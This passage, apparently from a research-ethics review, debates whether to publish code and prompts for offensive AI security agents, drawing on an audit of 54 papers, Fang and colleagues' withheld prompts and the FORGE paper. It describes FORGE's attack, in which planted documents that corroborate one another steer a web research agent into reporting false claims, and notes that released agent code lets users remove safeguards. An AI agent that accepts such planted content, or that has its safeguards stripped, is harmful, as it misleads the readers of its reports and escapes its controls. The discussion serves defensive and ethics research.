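The scientific argument for release is that others need the code and prompts to repeat an experiment. An AI agent's result can depend on the time limit, the number of attempts, a hint in the prompt or the definition of success, and a 13-page paper cannot describe every choice. For example, because Happe and Cito were open about cochise, readers can see that better models may not explain all of its improvement.

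Releasing details also helps outsiders catch exaggerated claims. The outsider who repeated Fort's FreeBSD test with the repaired code needed only enough detail about the original test, not special access. Without that check, security teams would have been misled about what cheap models could do, and some might have bought tools as a result.

Other researchers can study a released agent to work out how to detect or obstruct it. Four papers in the audit gave advice on this, including traps that waste an AI agent's time. But in 39 of the 54 papers, the main benefit authors named was easing the shortage of professional testers or making security testing available to more people. In eight, it was preparing defenders. These hopes are reasonable, but authors are not neutral judges of them, and there are still few documented cases of defenders using someone else's published system to fix software.

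### The case for withholding

The argument against releasing code is that a reader can misuse it as soon as it is public, while the benefits to science can often wait. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) lists disclosing vulnerabilities, tools and methods among the ways research can enable malicious actors. Happe and colleagues add that publishing an agent's source code shows attackers how to remove its safeguards. For example, if an agent refuses to attack machines outside an approved list, a user with the code can remove that restriction.

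Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from biology, where institutions review some research before publication because others could use it to cause great harm. A board with the right expertise could assess how an offensive AI system might spread and what it would let people do. Existing university boards are poorly suited to this, and USENIX warns authors not to expect them to understand security research. Happe and colleagues also point out that a dangerous pathogen is of little use to someone without an expensive laboratory, while almost anyone can afford to run a language model.

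Governments have tried to control such tools through export rules, with mixed results. In 2013, they added software for breaking into computers to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Researchers and companies objected that the change would also obstruct ordinary work, such as sending a vulnerability report abroad. The US declined to adopt the original wording, and member governments later narrowed the rule to permit legitimate security work. A restriction on discovery methods would face the same difficulty, because a maintainer and an attacker may need the same scaffold.

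### Fang and colleagues' withheld prompts

Fang and colleagues withheld the prompts for their 2024 agent, which exploited most of the known flaws it was given when it had their descriptions. This is the best-known decision to withhold in this field. The audit lists the paper on this agent and another they wrote that year among the four that withheld code or restricted access. In both papers, they also reported contacting the model's provider about the dangerous abilities they had seen, so they did more to prevent misuse than most researchers in the audit.

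Without the prompts, nobody else could check the result. The prompts might have contained only a general instruction to use the description, or they might have included hints about how to attack each flaw, in which case the success rate partly measured the researchers' skill. Readers could build a similar agent and test it, but if it did worse, they would not know whether the original claim was inflated or their own prompts were poor. With only 15 flaws in the test, a few well-chosen hints could have changed the success rate a great deal.

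Withholding the prompts probably made some attackers' work harder in 2024, when models needed more guidance. It is unlikely to protect anyone now, since current models can find and exploit flaws after a one-paragraph request. The harm to science has lasted longer, because people still quote the figures and can't check them. The team could have avoided much of this harm by publishing a hash commitment to the prompts and a date for releasing them. It could also have let an independent group repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement.

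### FORGE's partial release

A more recent paper, *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows how authors can publish a method without all the material needed to use it. It describes an attack on AI research agents, which search the web in several rounds and write a report. The attacker plants documents that support one another's false claims, so that the agent asks questions that lead it to more of the planted documents. With five planted documents, false claims made up 26.4% of the average report, with each kind of claim weighted by how strongly Pan and colleagues expected it to influence a reader.

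They published an explanation of the attack, outlines of the prompts, the code for measuring its effects, and a defence that repeatedly reminds the agent of the original question. In a test on ten questions, the defence reduced the share of false claims from 38.5% to 18.3%. They withheld the finished documents, the scripts that generate them automatically, and any tools for planting them on the live web. They said they wanted to let researchers audit the weakness and compare defences while withholding what would most directly make misuse easier.

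Omitting the 125 original documents provides modest protection. Pan and colleagues explain that a person chose each false story and its steps, a language model drafted the documents, and a person reviewed them. Someone with the paper and a good model could do the same in a few days. The omission mostly prevents immediate use by people unwilling to do that work. It also prevents other researchers from reproducing the exact figures, though they can test the defence against documents of their own.

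Researchers who build discovery systems could copy only part of the idea. In *FORGE*, the attack and the defence are separate software, so either can be published without the other. Attackers and maintainers would use the same scaffold to find vulnerabilities. Researchers can leave out the exploit stage, as Anthropic did, or release the tools for repairing flaws first, but they cannot publish a version of the search that works only for maintainers.

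### What the checklist would change

Happe and Cito end their audit with a checklist for authors of offensive agents. They took most of it from the 2026 conference rules and added several items of their own. The table applies the checklist to a paper whose authors built a system for finding vulnerabilities.

| Authors should | Effect on a vulnerability-finding paper |
|---|---|
| Write a separate ethics section | Little, beyond making the reasoning easy to find |
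| Identify the people affected, weigh benefits against harms and explain the decision to publish | Authors would have to consider maintainers who lack time to handle the reports |
| Reduce the harms or list those that remain | Authors would have to admit that nobody can patch a published method |
| Describe concrete ways to misuse the work | Authors might compare searching popular software with searching abandoned software |
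| Consider how better models would change the analysis | Authors would have to ask whether a scaffold that only finds crashes today could produce exploits next year |
| Consult an ethics board if the work involves people, other people's systems or the public internet | None for a search inside a sealed container |
| Report vulnerabilities, and tell model providers about ways around their safeguards | Reporting flaws is already normal, but reporting the prompts would be new |
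| Advise defenders how to protect themselves | Authors would have to help with repair, because nobody can detect a search on an attacker's own computer |

The item on better models would probably make the most difference. To answer it properly, authors would need to run their scaffold with at least two models and report how much the results improved. If a newer model doubled the number of flaws found, they would have a reason to give maintainers the scaffold first. If the newer model did just as well without the scaffold, withholding it would achieve little.

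The item on advice for defenders would also require more than most authors have provided. In the audit, 37 of the 54 papers gave defenders no advice, and another 13 gave only general precautions. Researchers who build a discovery system could name the projects they have already searched, release a tool that tests patches, or let maintainers use the system privately before publication.

Happe and Cito argue that conferences should ask about the terms of release, but their checklist has no item on justifying the release of code or prompts. The general question about why authors published their research could cover this, though an author could answer it by defending the paper without mentioning the scaffold. A better checklist would have separate questions about the prompts, scaffold, transcripts and exploits: who will receive each one, when, and what a reader could do with it that they could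 not do with the paper alone. An author might then decide to publish the prompts immediately, give maintainers the scaffold three months before everyone else, and show the exploits only to reviewers.
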